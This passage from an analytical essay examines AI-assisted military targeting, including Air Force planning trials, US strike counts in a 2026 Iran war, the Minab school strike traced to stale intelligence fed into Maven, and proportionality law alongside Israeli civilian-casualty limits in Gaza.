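In the second experiment, the tools had to choose the best available weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. Henley reports in the Air Force press release *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. These solutions were for only about 20 problems, around 300 for each, so they don't amount to six times the army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes to read those for one problem.

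According to the press release, the software was as accurate as humans. In one case, though, only 70 percent of its recommendations were valid. The developers had been given only two weeks, and the Air Force calculated that one change to the algorithm would have raised the figure to more than 90 percent.

The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted that an official named Claude (a person, not the AI model) was more cautious with reporters than the release was. He said that AI was producing more results, and faster, but that for the foreseeable future people would have to check that they were all viable. Breaking Defense (2025) added that subtle errors are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. Claude expected later versions to bring the error rate back down, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that it already matched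 the human rate.

In the third experiment, in September 2025, people and software tools produced whole plans, such as a route for a bomber with refuelling and protection along the way. People took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The best tool took less than a minute and reached 97 percent, according to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. If each attempt yields one plan, people produced about 1.5 sound plans an hour and the best tool at least 58. Counting only sound plans gives a much better measure of the rate, and it makes the case for the software look stronger.

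The 97 percent result needs some discounting because it belongs to the best of several tools, and the Air Force set a scenario that its training doesn't usually cover, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) points out. The unfamiliar scenario may explain why the humans did so badly. The simulation couldn't fully model weather, so people added closed airfields and delays by hand. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. The Air Force saw no invented facts in the outputs this time.

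The 97 percent score covers planning but not the earlier step of identifying targets, where Maven had scored 60 percent. A plan can have the right aircraft, enough fuel and a safe route, and still send the bomber to an embassy misidentified as a military target.

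## The 2026 Iran war: 1,000 targets in the first day

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 produced figures from real strikes, whereas the Army and Air Force trials had used practice targets and simulated bombers. Two days into the war, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. By one Pentagon count, NATO struck about 900 targets in the entire Kosovo war.

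### The announced counts

Nearly all the public totals come from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury. Every row below counts only the targets that American forces struck, not the number of strikes or bombs.

The totals for 12 March, 28 March and 6 April are from three CENTCOM fact sheets: *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and a later *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The other totals are from news reports of American military statements. The first-day total is from Defense One (2026), the three-day total is from Phillips (2026), *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*, and the ten-day total is from Rudaw. The total for 17 March is from Kurdistan24's *U.S. Central Command Reports Major Strikes in Operation Epic Fury Against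 Iran*, the total for 25 March is from Israel National News, and the total for 1 April is from Kurdistan24's *12,300 Targets Struck, 13,000 Combat Flights in One Month of Iran Campaign* (2026).

| Date | US targets struck so far | Average per day since the start |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 72 hours | Over 1,700 | About 570 |
| 10 March | Over 5,000 | About 500 |
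| 12 March | About 6,000 | About 460 |
| 17 March | Over 7,000 | About 390 |
| 25 March | Over 10,000 | About 380 |
| 28 March | Over 11,000 | About 380 |
| 1 April | Over 12,300 | About 370 |
| 6 April | Over 13,000 | About 340 |

The bombing stopped after 38 days, and CENTCOM's total for the whole campaign stayed at "more than 13,000". The first day supplied about 1,000 of these. The other 12,000 took 37 days, or about 320 a day, so the sustained pace was roughly a third of the famous one. (The totals are too round to show much about any single week.)

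Joint American and Israeli figures are easy to confuse with American ones. The Wall Street Journal reported early in the war that the two countries had together struck around 2,000 targets, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US targets numerous Iranian military assets in first day of operation*. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* reported that the American total alone was close to 2,000 by 4 March. When Cooper announced the 10,000th American target on 25 March, he said that Israel's strikes would add "thousands more" but gave no exact number.

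Gulf News also noted that the targets included individual launchers, radars and bunkers as well as whole installations. For Iran's sea mines, Cooper counted strikes and mines rather than targets. He told Congress in May that more than 700 airstrikes had destroyed over 90 percent of about 8,000 mines, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Destroyed Most of Iran's Sea Mines, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). That is about ten mines per strike. The strikes could have hit 700 targets, or far fewer if crews repeatedly struck the same depots.

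### Targets prepared before the war

Caine said the campaign followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against these targets, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. An Israeli official told The Wall Street Journal that the two countries had spent thousands of hours building a joint target list in the months before the war. The size of that list isn't public, but if the two air forces struck around 2,000 targets within days and Israel then struck thousands on its own, Israel must have started with a large bank of Iranian targets, found new ones very quickly, or both.

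The first day's total is therefore weak evidence of how many targets anyone could generate in a day. If American staffs had prepared their first 1,000 targets over six months, they would have generated between five and six a day, and the force could still have struck all 1,000 on the first day. The number of targets struck fell to about 350 a day over the next two days. This could be because the first day's targets had been prepared in advance or, more simply, because ships and missile batteries fired a prepared opening salvo that they couldn't repeat every day.

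This weakens CSIS's claim of a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, because a force without Maven can also strike a full target bank quickly if it has enough aircraft and missiles. Maven could still have made a real difference on the first day by helping to match 1,000 targets with weapons and crews and put them in order, but that would be an improvement in planning a large attack rather than in finding targets.

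### What limited the pace

An unnamed official claimed that Maven had a capacity of 5,000 targets a day. At that rate, American forces would have struck the war's 13,000 targets in about two and a half days. They averaged 340 a day, 7 percent of the claimed capacity. The 5,000 were probably candidate targets, so something between listing a target and striking it must have limited how many were struck.

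The supply of aircraft alone would have kept the force far below 5,000 targets a day. By 1 April CENTCOM had counted 13,000 combat flights and 12,300 targets struck, or slightly more than one flight per target. At that ratio, 5,000 targets a day would take about 5,300 daily flights, and CENTCOM averaged about 390. The ratio is rough because ships and ground launchers hit some targets without a flight, and "combat flights" may include escorts and tankers. But even with a large error in the ratio, the force would be several thousand flights a day short.

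The number of flights doesn't explain why the pace failed to pick up again later in March:

| Period | Combat flights per day | Targets per day | Targets per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February to 17 March | About 360 | About 390 | 1.08 |
| 18 March to 1 April | About 430 | About 350 | 0.82 |

In the second period, crews flew more and struck fewer targets per flight. Perhaps the remaining targets were harder to destroy, or crews spent more time hunting for launchers that moved. Missiles fired on the first day also raised the earlier period's figures. Without that day's 1,000 targets, the two periods had about the same number of targets per day, though the later one still took more flights.

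The list of targets was long enough to keep the force busy. In July, Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reported that American forces had left 20 percent of the designated targets of Epic Fury unstruck. If the 13,000 they struck were the other 80 percent, the arithmetic is:

whole list: 13,000 ÷ 0.8 = 16,250

targets left: 16,250 − 13,000 = 3,250

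At the average pace, those 3,250 targets would have lasted another nine or ten days. At 5,000 a day, the entire list would have run out in just over three days. The estimate holds only if CENTCOM defined a target the same way for both figures, which it may not have done. Even so, a force working at the claimed capacity would soon run out of Iranian targets unless it kept finding new ones or lowered its standards.

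There is little evidence that munitions set the limit. Caine warned in July about a shortage of interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles and drones, but that would make a commander worry about retaliation, not stop him from dropping bombs. Waiting for approval had held NATO back in 1999, but accounts of the first day describe people rushing to finalise targets, and none describes pilots waiting for permission. The most likely limit is therefore how many attacks the available aircraft, ships and crews could carry out in a day. Israel attacked about 430 targets a day in Gaza during the first five weeks of that war, which is in the same range, although it was using different software and bombing a much smaller and closer territory.

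### What officials have confirmed about AI

Less than two weeks into the war, Cooper said his forces were using a "variety of advanced AI tools" to help leaders decide faster than the enemy could react, according to O'Connor's Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). He also gave an assurance that humans would make the final decisions. These statements officially confirm that AI was in use, but they don't establish how many of the 1,000 targets involved AI, or at which stage.

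The more specific claims come from outside the government or from anonymous sources. CSIS says Maven helped with the first 1,000 targets. It also cites press reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's language model, Claude, through Maven during the war. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, confirmed in March that his company's products were integrated with Anthropic's. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had relied on a single AI vendor, but he was discussing how hard it would be to replace one, not what the model had done in Iran.

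The fullest description of how CENTCOM used Maven is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its main sources are unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into a strike on the war's first day. They said that in past conflicts staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, which included checking how each target fitted the operation's objectives. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. This is compatible with the thousands of hours that went into the joint list, because staff can build up files on sites over months and then assemble a day's list from them in minutes, though at that speed they have to trust that the files are accurate.

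### The school in Minab

One of the first day's 1,000 targets was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times. The two-storey building stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts the school less than 100 yards from a Guard naval base.

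President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Two US officials told Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that by 6 March American investigators also thought their own forces were probably responsible. The areas where the allies were operating also suggested that the United States was responsible, since it was attacking naval targets in the south while Israel operated further west and north.

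The reported number of dead rose and then fell. By 6 March Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva had said the strike killed 150 students. A week later Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180 dead, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), and on 24 March Livingstone reported at least 168. In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) breaks this down into 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and a teacher's unborn child. Some outlets kept using the earlier numbers. In June, ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) still gave more than 165. In September Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123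 children.

The United States has not confirmed any of these tolls. Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News in March that every figure came from the Iranian government, and asked what 65 boys had been doing in a girls' school. The prosecutor's list has 73 boys and 47 girls, so calling it a girls' school was probably wrong or incomplete. Zand also said that the school served the children of Guard naval personnel, but those children would still be civilians.

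### What the Americans knew about the building

American intelligence had identified the site as military years earlier and never corrected the entry, although the changes were visible in satellite pictures. According to Amnesty International's analysis of such pictures, the wall between the school and the base went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 builders seem to have finished the separate walls and entrances, and a picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

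At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies information for targeting. As with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the correct information existed but never reached the database used for targeting.

As the war approached, staff looked for strikes that might paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on CENTCOM's list. The school, still classified as a Guard facility, was entered into Maven with the other potential targets, and Maven recommended striking it on the first day. According to the officials, some people at CENTCOM expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but the officials couldn't explain this expectation.

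So far, nobody has shown that AI mistook the school for a base. People had mislabeled the site long before anyone entered it into Maven. It is not known whether the software's ranking moved the site up the list, or whether anyone looked at a recent image of it afterwards. "Over-reliance on AI" in this case seems to mean that people relied on the software for a check it wasn't doing.

Palantir said that it wasn't responsible for the data fed into Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect things the contract doesn't promise. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags contradictions that people may have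 missed. A person familiar with the work said the function has already caught some anomalies.

This is a point in favour of AI in targeting, because software could compare the date on every label in a list with newer satellite pictures, a tedious job that people skip. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

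### An inquiry without a published report

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 13 March that a general from outside CENTCOM would lead a formal investigation. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said. In May, Cooper told Congress that he was committed to transparency.

Senators tried in June to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its report on the school strike, and lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The next day Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

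That same month, a UN fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Lamerd strike hit a sports complex and a residential area, killing 22 people. The mission found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes.

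In October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that the report would not come out before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to submit the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force its release. The Pentagon still had not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared. Almost everything known about the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials who described only part of what they had found.

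### Whether the pace contributed

Those officials think it did. They said the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming assault in the last days of February, which left less time to finalise targets and created a sense of urgency. They also cited the old data, the reliance on Maven and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. None of them is reported to have mentioned a required number of targets, so the 1,000 looks more like the result of an order for a massive attack than a goal.

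There are good reasons to doubt that more time in late February would have saved the school. The database entry had been wrong for nearly a decade, including years when nobody was in a hurry. The CIA also picked the wrong building in 1999, when it had weeks to nominate a single target.

The missing review by the civilian-harm staff had other causes as well. Hegseth had cut CENTCOM's team from ten people to one, and the command had decided not to involve it in planning. Suppose a reviewer needs half an hour to compare a target's label with recent pictures:

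total work: 1,000 targets × 0.5 hours = 500 hours

team of ten, eight hours a day: 500 ÷ 80 ≈ 6 working days

one person: 500 ÷ 8 ≈ 63 working days

The old team would have had plenty of time to do this check on every first-day target during the months of planning, but one person would have needed three months, even if the war had moved slowly. The review also might not have caught the error, since checking the age of the underlying intelligence was not the team's main task.

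How much the late rush explains depends on when staff added the school to the list of proposed strikes. It explains a great deal if they added it in the final days to make the assault bigger, but little if the school had been listed for months, because people had already had a chance to check it. The officials' published remarks don't settle this, but the Pentagon's report presumably could.

The pace may also have done harm even if no one skipped a check. The campaign began at 1:15 a.m. in Washington, which is mid-morning in Iran. An attack meant to hit everything at once, before the enemy can respond, leaves little freedom to choose the hour for each target. The same missiles at midnight local time would have destroyed the same building and probably killed far fewer people. The planners would answer that surprise protects their own forces and that a slower start would have given Iran time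 to fire back. That is a serious concern, but it applied more to missile launchers than to a naval compound's outbuildings.

Hurry can cause such errors without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, and investigators blamed mistakes by an overwhelmed crew. At Minab, the pace probably contributed, mostly by making it tempting to assume that Maven had done checks that nobody had done. But the uncorrected database and the absent reviewers look like more important causes.

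One known wrong target among 1,000 would be close to the one in 900 that the Pentagon claimed for Kosovo. But the error at Minab became known because so many children died there. A missile strike that destroys an empty warehouse with an outdated label may never be noticed.

### A target list nearly used up

The ceasefire that followed the 38 days of bombing did not last. *U.S. and Iran Agree to Halt Attacks after New Round of Airstrikes* (D'Urso, 2026) describes how the United States bombed targets on the Iranian coast in late June, after an attack on a commercial vessel, and how the two sides then agreed to another halt. On 14 May, Cooper had told the Senate that his forces had met every military objective and had moved on to a naval blockade of Iran's ports (Stars and Stripes, 2026). He also conceded that Iran kept "a very moderate, if not small, capability" to strike its neighbours, according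 to *Iran military threat is diminished but not eliminated, CENTCOM chief says* (Air Force Times, 2026).

That halt was also short. On 11 July American forces hit about 140 targets in their third round of strikes that week, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Finish Latest Round of Strikes Against Iran* (2026). The strikes went on for about two weeks along Iran's southern coast and around the Strait of Hormuz, through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf.

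Two sources told Axios that Cooper then advised stopping. He said that the strikes had significantly reduced Iran's ability to attack ships and that his forces had mostly exhausted the designated targets. He said the president could return to major combat and strike the remaining 20 percent of the Epic Fury list, but that otherwise there was no point in continuing. Trump paused the strikes on Friday 24 July, partly because of this advice.

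Axios was describing the two-week campaign around the strait, but later accounts have applied Cooper's remark more broadly. In O'Connor's article, Cooper says that the list of targets in all of Iran was nearly exhausted. The country still had about 3,000 designated targets, if the estimate based on the 20 percent figure is right.

Even in its narrower form, the report points to a limit on faster targeting. Software can shorten the work on each candidate, but it can't put more missile batteries on a stretch of coast. One Israeli officer said that officers lowered Lavender's threshold when they ran short of names. Cooper, by contrast, reportedly treated a nearly empty list as a reason to stop, as a commander should if he regards the list as a means to an end.

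The war continued despite the pause. Six months after the war began, Iran was still sending drones against ships in the strait, PBS reported in August. In the autumn, the United States reduced its troop numbers in the region while indirect talks continued, according to CBS News' *U.S. reduces troop footprint in Mideast as indirect talks with Iran continue*.

By 4 December the talks had produced no settlement. Iran's top security official, Mohsen Rezaei, said that day that the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The White House maintains the shipping lanes are open. Britain's maritime monitoring centre recorded at least 17 attacks on ships in November, and oil cost over 30 percent more than before the war. The American blockade had turned back or redirected at least 163 vessels.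 Trump said the blockade was enough without a deal or new American strikes, but he thought it "would make sense" for Israel to resume bombing once it had a new government.

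## Whether target counts displace judgments of proportionality

The school in Minab was not a lawful target, so the American failure there came before any question of proportionality. But a force can also break the law even if every target on its list is a real military target, because the law limits how much civilian harm an attack on such a target may cause. Someone has to weigh that harm against the military gain from each attack. A goal for the number of targets could leave less time for this weighing, lead an army to replace it with a fixed limit on civilian deaths, or lead it to attack targets of little military value.

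### The legal test

The proportionality rule comes from *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that added to the Geneva Conventions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the text. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

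Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimize civilian harm, and they must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to be excessive. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. A report on an expert meeting convened by the ICRC explains that civilian harm is lawful only if the attacker both took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm. So a strike that kills two civilians can be unlawful if the attacker could easily have spared them by waiting until evening.

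The proportionality test concerns what the attacker could expect before the strike. In a research paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Gillard (2018) asks whether the attack will cause the civilian harm and whether the attacker could reasonably have foreseen it. Death tolls are therefore only indirect evidence of how well a commander weighed a case, since a strike may have been lawful even if it killed 40 people nobody could have known were there, or unlawful even if it killed nobody.

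The treaty applies the proportionality test to "an attack", so a force can't offset one excessive strike against ten that harm no civilians. Where an attack begins and ends is somewhat open to argument. Several NATO members declared when they joined the treaty that they would judge the advantage of an attack as a whole. A coordinated raid on one radar network might count as a single attack, but a day's strikes on unrelated targets do not. Article 51 also forbids bombarding clearly separate military targets in a town as if they were one.

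Military gain and civilian harm have no common unit. An attack may destroy a rocket launcher but also kill a family and destroy their home, and the treaty gives no formula for weighing one against the other. Two conscientious commanders could disagree about a hard case, although they would presumably agree that killing 50 people to destroy one lorry-load of rifles was excessive.

A judgment of proportionality can also change after a target is approved. Article 57 requires a force to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. Suppose planners approve a night strike on a rocket warehouse because they expect it to be unoccupied, and a drone then shows families sheltering inside. They have to reassess whether the strike is proportionate, even if headquarters has already counted the warehouse as an approved target. A target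 bank makes this duty more demanding because some of its estimates may be months old.

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the protocol. The United States and Iran signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed, according to *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The central rule, on proportionality, still binds these three states because it is also customary law. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, part of a study for the ICRC, found that state practice had established it as such in wars between states and in wars against armed groups. An ICRC paper on cyber operations also cites customary rules for the duties to refrain from an excessive attack and to call one off. The ICRC's study says custom also requires attackers to pick the least harmful of several similar targets, but the United States has disputed this.

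### Less time for each case

The law requires attackers to do what is feasible but sets no minimum time for a decision. The ICRC's casebook notes that the meaning of "feasible" is disputed and that the importance and urgency of destroying a target can affect what is feasible. There is almost no time for inquiry when a rocket crew is about to fire, but there is plenty when the target is a warehouse that has stood in the same place for years. A daily goal makes the staff busier but doesn't make striking the warehouse more urgent, so it is hard to see how the goal could excuse skipping a check.

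Time matters most when the facts are unclear. Under the protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, and an attacker in doubt must presume that a house or a school is not in military use. An unfinished inquiry should therefore end without an attack. But if a headquarters gets credit only for approved targets, a case that an analyst can't resolve adds nothing to its total, which gives the staff a reason to stop doubting too early. The US Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour largely avoided this problem, because decisions to dismiss a target also counted.

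Haste can also make estimates of civilian harm less accurate. In December 2024 The New York Times published an investigation of how Israel had approved its strikes in Gaza. Its reporters reviewed dozens of military documents and interviewed over 100 soldiers and other people, more than 25 of whom had helped to approve strikes, according to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*. They found that the army had often estimated the risk to civilians from phone activity across a broad area, whereas in earlier operations it had usually tracked who was in the targeted building. The air force sometimes bombed a target only hours after analysts had identified it.

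An officer deciding whether to bomb a building needs an estimate of how many people are in it, and an estimate for the whole area can get this wrong even when its total is right. In a hypothetical neighbourhood, 1,000 people lived in 100 buildings before the war. Phone data correctly suggests that 800 have fled, and the software spreads the remaining 200 evenly, assigning two to each building. But those 200 have gathered in the ten buildings with good cellars, 20 in each. The software's estimate is therefore 18 too low for each of those ten buildings and two too high for each of the other 90.

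Cox, the former military lawyer who criticised Elliott, argues that armies do not need a formal estimate for every attack. He says soldiers in the field who need a strike at short notice use a shorter method, and troops defending themselves need no estimate, though the law still applies to them. He recalls that in Afghanistan he often found problems in target files that a less specialised reader would have missed, and that several times his objections stopped a strike that would "undoubtedly" have hurt civilians. Cox does not think a lawyer must read every file, but his experience suggests that when review shrinks, some strikes go ahead that a specialist would have stopped.

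Software can add another shortcut. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, Israeli academics who defend the army's procedures, describe a tool called Fire Factory that combines developing a target with planning how to attack it. Elliott considers this a red flag because he wants the people who choose the bomb kept apart from the people who decide what to attack. Cox replies that the two groups work side by side in good units and that separating them would put civilians at greater risk. They may be addressing different questions, since analysts and planners can share a room and still do both jobs properly. Elliott's worry is more convincing if old targets went straight into the tool without another review, but he doesn't claim to know that this happened.

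There is good evidence that scrutiny of targets in Gaza became quicker and cruder in the first weeks of the war. One officer described spending 20 seconds on each name Lavender produced, and the Times investigation found the same haste in later steps. It is less clear how much of this came from a demand for more targets. Officers remembered superiors shouting for them, which suggests the demand contributed, but the shock of 7 October would have hurried the checks as well.

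### A fixed limit on civilian deaths

A busy headquarters can avoid much of the weighing that proportionality requires by deciding in advance how many civilian deaths an officer may accept. The Times reported that at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, the army's command authorized mid-ranking officers to strike thousands of targets in Gaza, including junior operatives, and to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. Previously, officers approved most strikes only after concluding that no civilians would die. They sometimes accepted up to five deaths, and rarely ten or more.

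Two of the six officers who described Lavender had already given similar figures. They said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant whom the software marked, and that it had several times authorised more than 100 for a senior commander. The Times also found strikes on Hamas leaders that endangered over 100 civilians each. The two investigations may have shared some sources, but the newspaper also had documents, and the army confirmed that its rules had changed. The limits are therefore better established than most of what the public knows about Lavender. (Later reports, such as those in Dawn and The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, repeat the newspaper's findings and don't add to the evidence.)

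A preset limit on expected civilian deaths isn't unlawful in itself. American commanders must also refer a strike to the defense secretary or the president if the expected civilian harm is above a set level. Used this way, the limit determines who judges whether the strike is proportionate. Similarly, a senior Israeli officer told the Times that the army passed authority down from the senior commanders who normally held it because it believed that the country's existence was at stake and that it had to carry out thousands of strikes quickly. On this account, an officer with a limit of 20 deaths still had to refuse a strike expected to kill ten civilians if that harm would be excessive.

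The limit replaces the weighing if officers treat every strike below it as already justified. Suppose a strike on a junior militant guarding a storeroom would probably kill 19 neighbours, while a strike on a commander directing an attack would probably kill 25. Only the first is within the limit, although the second has a much stronger case. The limits that Lavender's sources described did allow more deaths for higher ranks, which is a rough form of weighing. But they set the same allowance for every junior militant, whether he was about to fire a rocket or had not reported for duty in a year. The law requires the advantage to be "concrete and direct", and a man's rank alone doesn't establish that.

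A higher limit also makes more targets available. In another invented case, an army knows where 100 militants live:

| Civilian deaths expected in a strike | Homes | Average per strike | Total expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 5 | 30 | 3 | 90 |
| 6 to 20 | 40 | 12 | 480 |
| More than 20 | 10 | Over the limit | Over the limit |

With a limit of five, the army can attack 50 homes, with 90 expected deaths. With a limit of 20, it can attack 90 homes, with 570 expected deaths. The number of targets nearly doubles, while expected deaths rise more than sixfold. The higher limit adds targets without the army finding anybody new, as lowering Lavender's cut-off does.

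According to Ynet's summary, Israel raised the number of civilians it could endanger in each strike in order to expand the pool of targets significantly. Of these cases, this one most directly links wanting more targets to changing the judgment of proportionality. Expanding the pool was part of a promise to destroy Hamas, so the army was not simply pursuing numbers for their own sake.

### The daily limit of 500

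At 10:50 p.m. on 8 October, the army's command issued another order, which allowed strikes on military targets to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The army withdrew this limit two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they considered lawful.

The daily limit worked differently from the limit of 20 for each strike:

strikes a day if each risks 20 lives: 500 ÷ 20 = 25

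average risk per target at 540 targets a day: 500 ÷ 540 ≈ 0.93 lives

The army struck about 540 targets a day in the first five days of the war. At that pace, it could have stayed within the daily limit only if the average strike risked less than one civilian life. Striking more targets a day would have required choosing strikes with a lower average risk to civilians. The limit of 20 per strike does not cap the daily total.

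Israeli military sources told the Times that the daily figure of 500 was a precaution meant to restrict the number of strikes. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at the US Military Academy at West Point, thought mid-level officers might instead have read it as a "quota" of permissible civilian deaths. Both could be right, since people often come to treat a limit as an amount to use. However, Schmitt was describing a risk, and no officer has reported trying to use up the 500. After the army withdrew the limit, the authorities in Gaza often reported more than 500 deaths a day, but it isn't known how many of the dead were civilians or had been killed on earlier days.

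Formally, withdrawing the limit left officers to apply the legal test to each attack, as the law requires. Whether they did is unclear. The Times reported that some commanders worked hard to maintain standards, while five senior officers used the slang phrase "harbu darbu" to describe the army's mood. The Forward explains the phrase as attacking an enemy without restraint.

Two attacks on the same man show how much the army's practice had changed. In 2014, the army telephoned the neighbours of Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and used a "roof knock", its procedure for warning people to leave a building, before bombing his home. Everyone got out, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023, it gave no warning before bombing a house he was visiting. The strike killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old baby. The 2014 warnings saved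 the civilians but let al-Najjar escape, which gives an army that badly wants to kill its target a reason not to warn. The treaty requires a warning only where circumstances permit, so the missing warning doesn't by itself make the second attack unlawful. The commander would still have had to judge that killing al-Najjar was worth the deaths he expected in that house.

The army told the newspaper that it had "consistently been employing means and methods that adhere to the law". It described the conditions in Gaza as unprecedented, citing the scale of the Hamas attack, the tunnels and the use of civilians as human shields. The protocol forbids using civilians as shields, so Hamas broke the law if it did this. But under Article 51, such a violation does not release the other side from its duties towards civilians. The tunnels and shields make harm harder to avoid and can affect which precautions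 are feasible, but the army must still decide whether the harm is excessive.

The Times's *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* uses data from Airwars, a London-based group that records civilian harm, to show the effect of the new rules. It counts 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, for a total of at least 2,040 deaths. The count doesn't show what officers expected in each case, but so many such strikes are hard to attribute to bad luck.

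Starting in November 2023, the army tightened its procedures again and halved the number of civilians that officers could endanger in strikes on less important targets. The Forward reports that the army was still willing to accept more civilian deaths than before the war.

It is well documented that Israel set limits and raised them sharply, partly to have more targets to attack. It is much less certain how often officers stopped weighing the proportionality of strikes that fell below the limit, and only the records of individual strikes could settle that.

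### When each further target matters less

A target goal can lead to excessive harm even if analysts are careful and nobody has set a limit on deaths. Suppose an army ranks 600 genuine military targets by how much it would gain from destroying each one, and every strike carries 0.5 expected civilian deaths. (That might mean that every second strike kills one person, or that one in 40 kills 20.) If the goal rises from 200 targets to 600, the added cost is:

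(600 − 200) × 0.5 = 200 expected deaths

The army accepts these 200 deaths for the least valuable targets on its list. To see what it gets in return, military advantage needs a number, so the table uses invented points:

| Rank on the list | Points per target | Total points | Expected deaths | Points per expected death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| 201 to 400 | 4 | 800 | 100 | 8 |
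| 401 to 600 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 2 |

Tripling the goal triples the expected deaths, from 100 to 300, but raises the total advantage by only half, from 2,000 points to 3,000. The army still gains an average of 10 points per expected death, which may look respectable in a report, but it gains only two per expected death from the last 200 targets.

Suppose the commander thinks that anything below five points per expected death is excessive. If he judges each attack separately, as the law requires, he stops after 400 targets. With a goal of 600, he must either fall short or approve 200 attacks that he considers unlawful. The goal does no damage if he can miss it without consequences, but if his superiors will blame him for falling short, the easiest solution is to persuade himself that the 500th target matters more than he thought.

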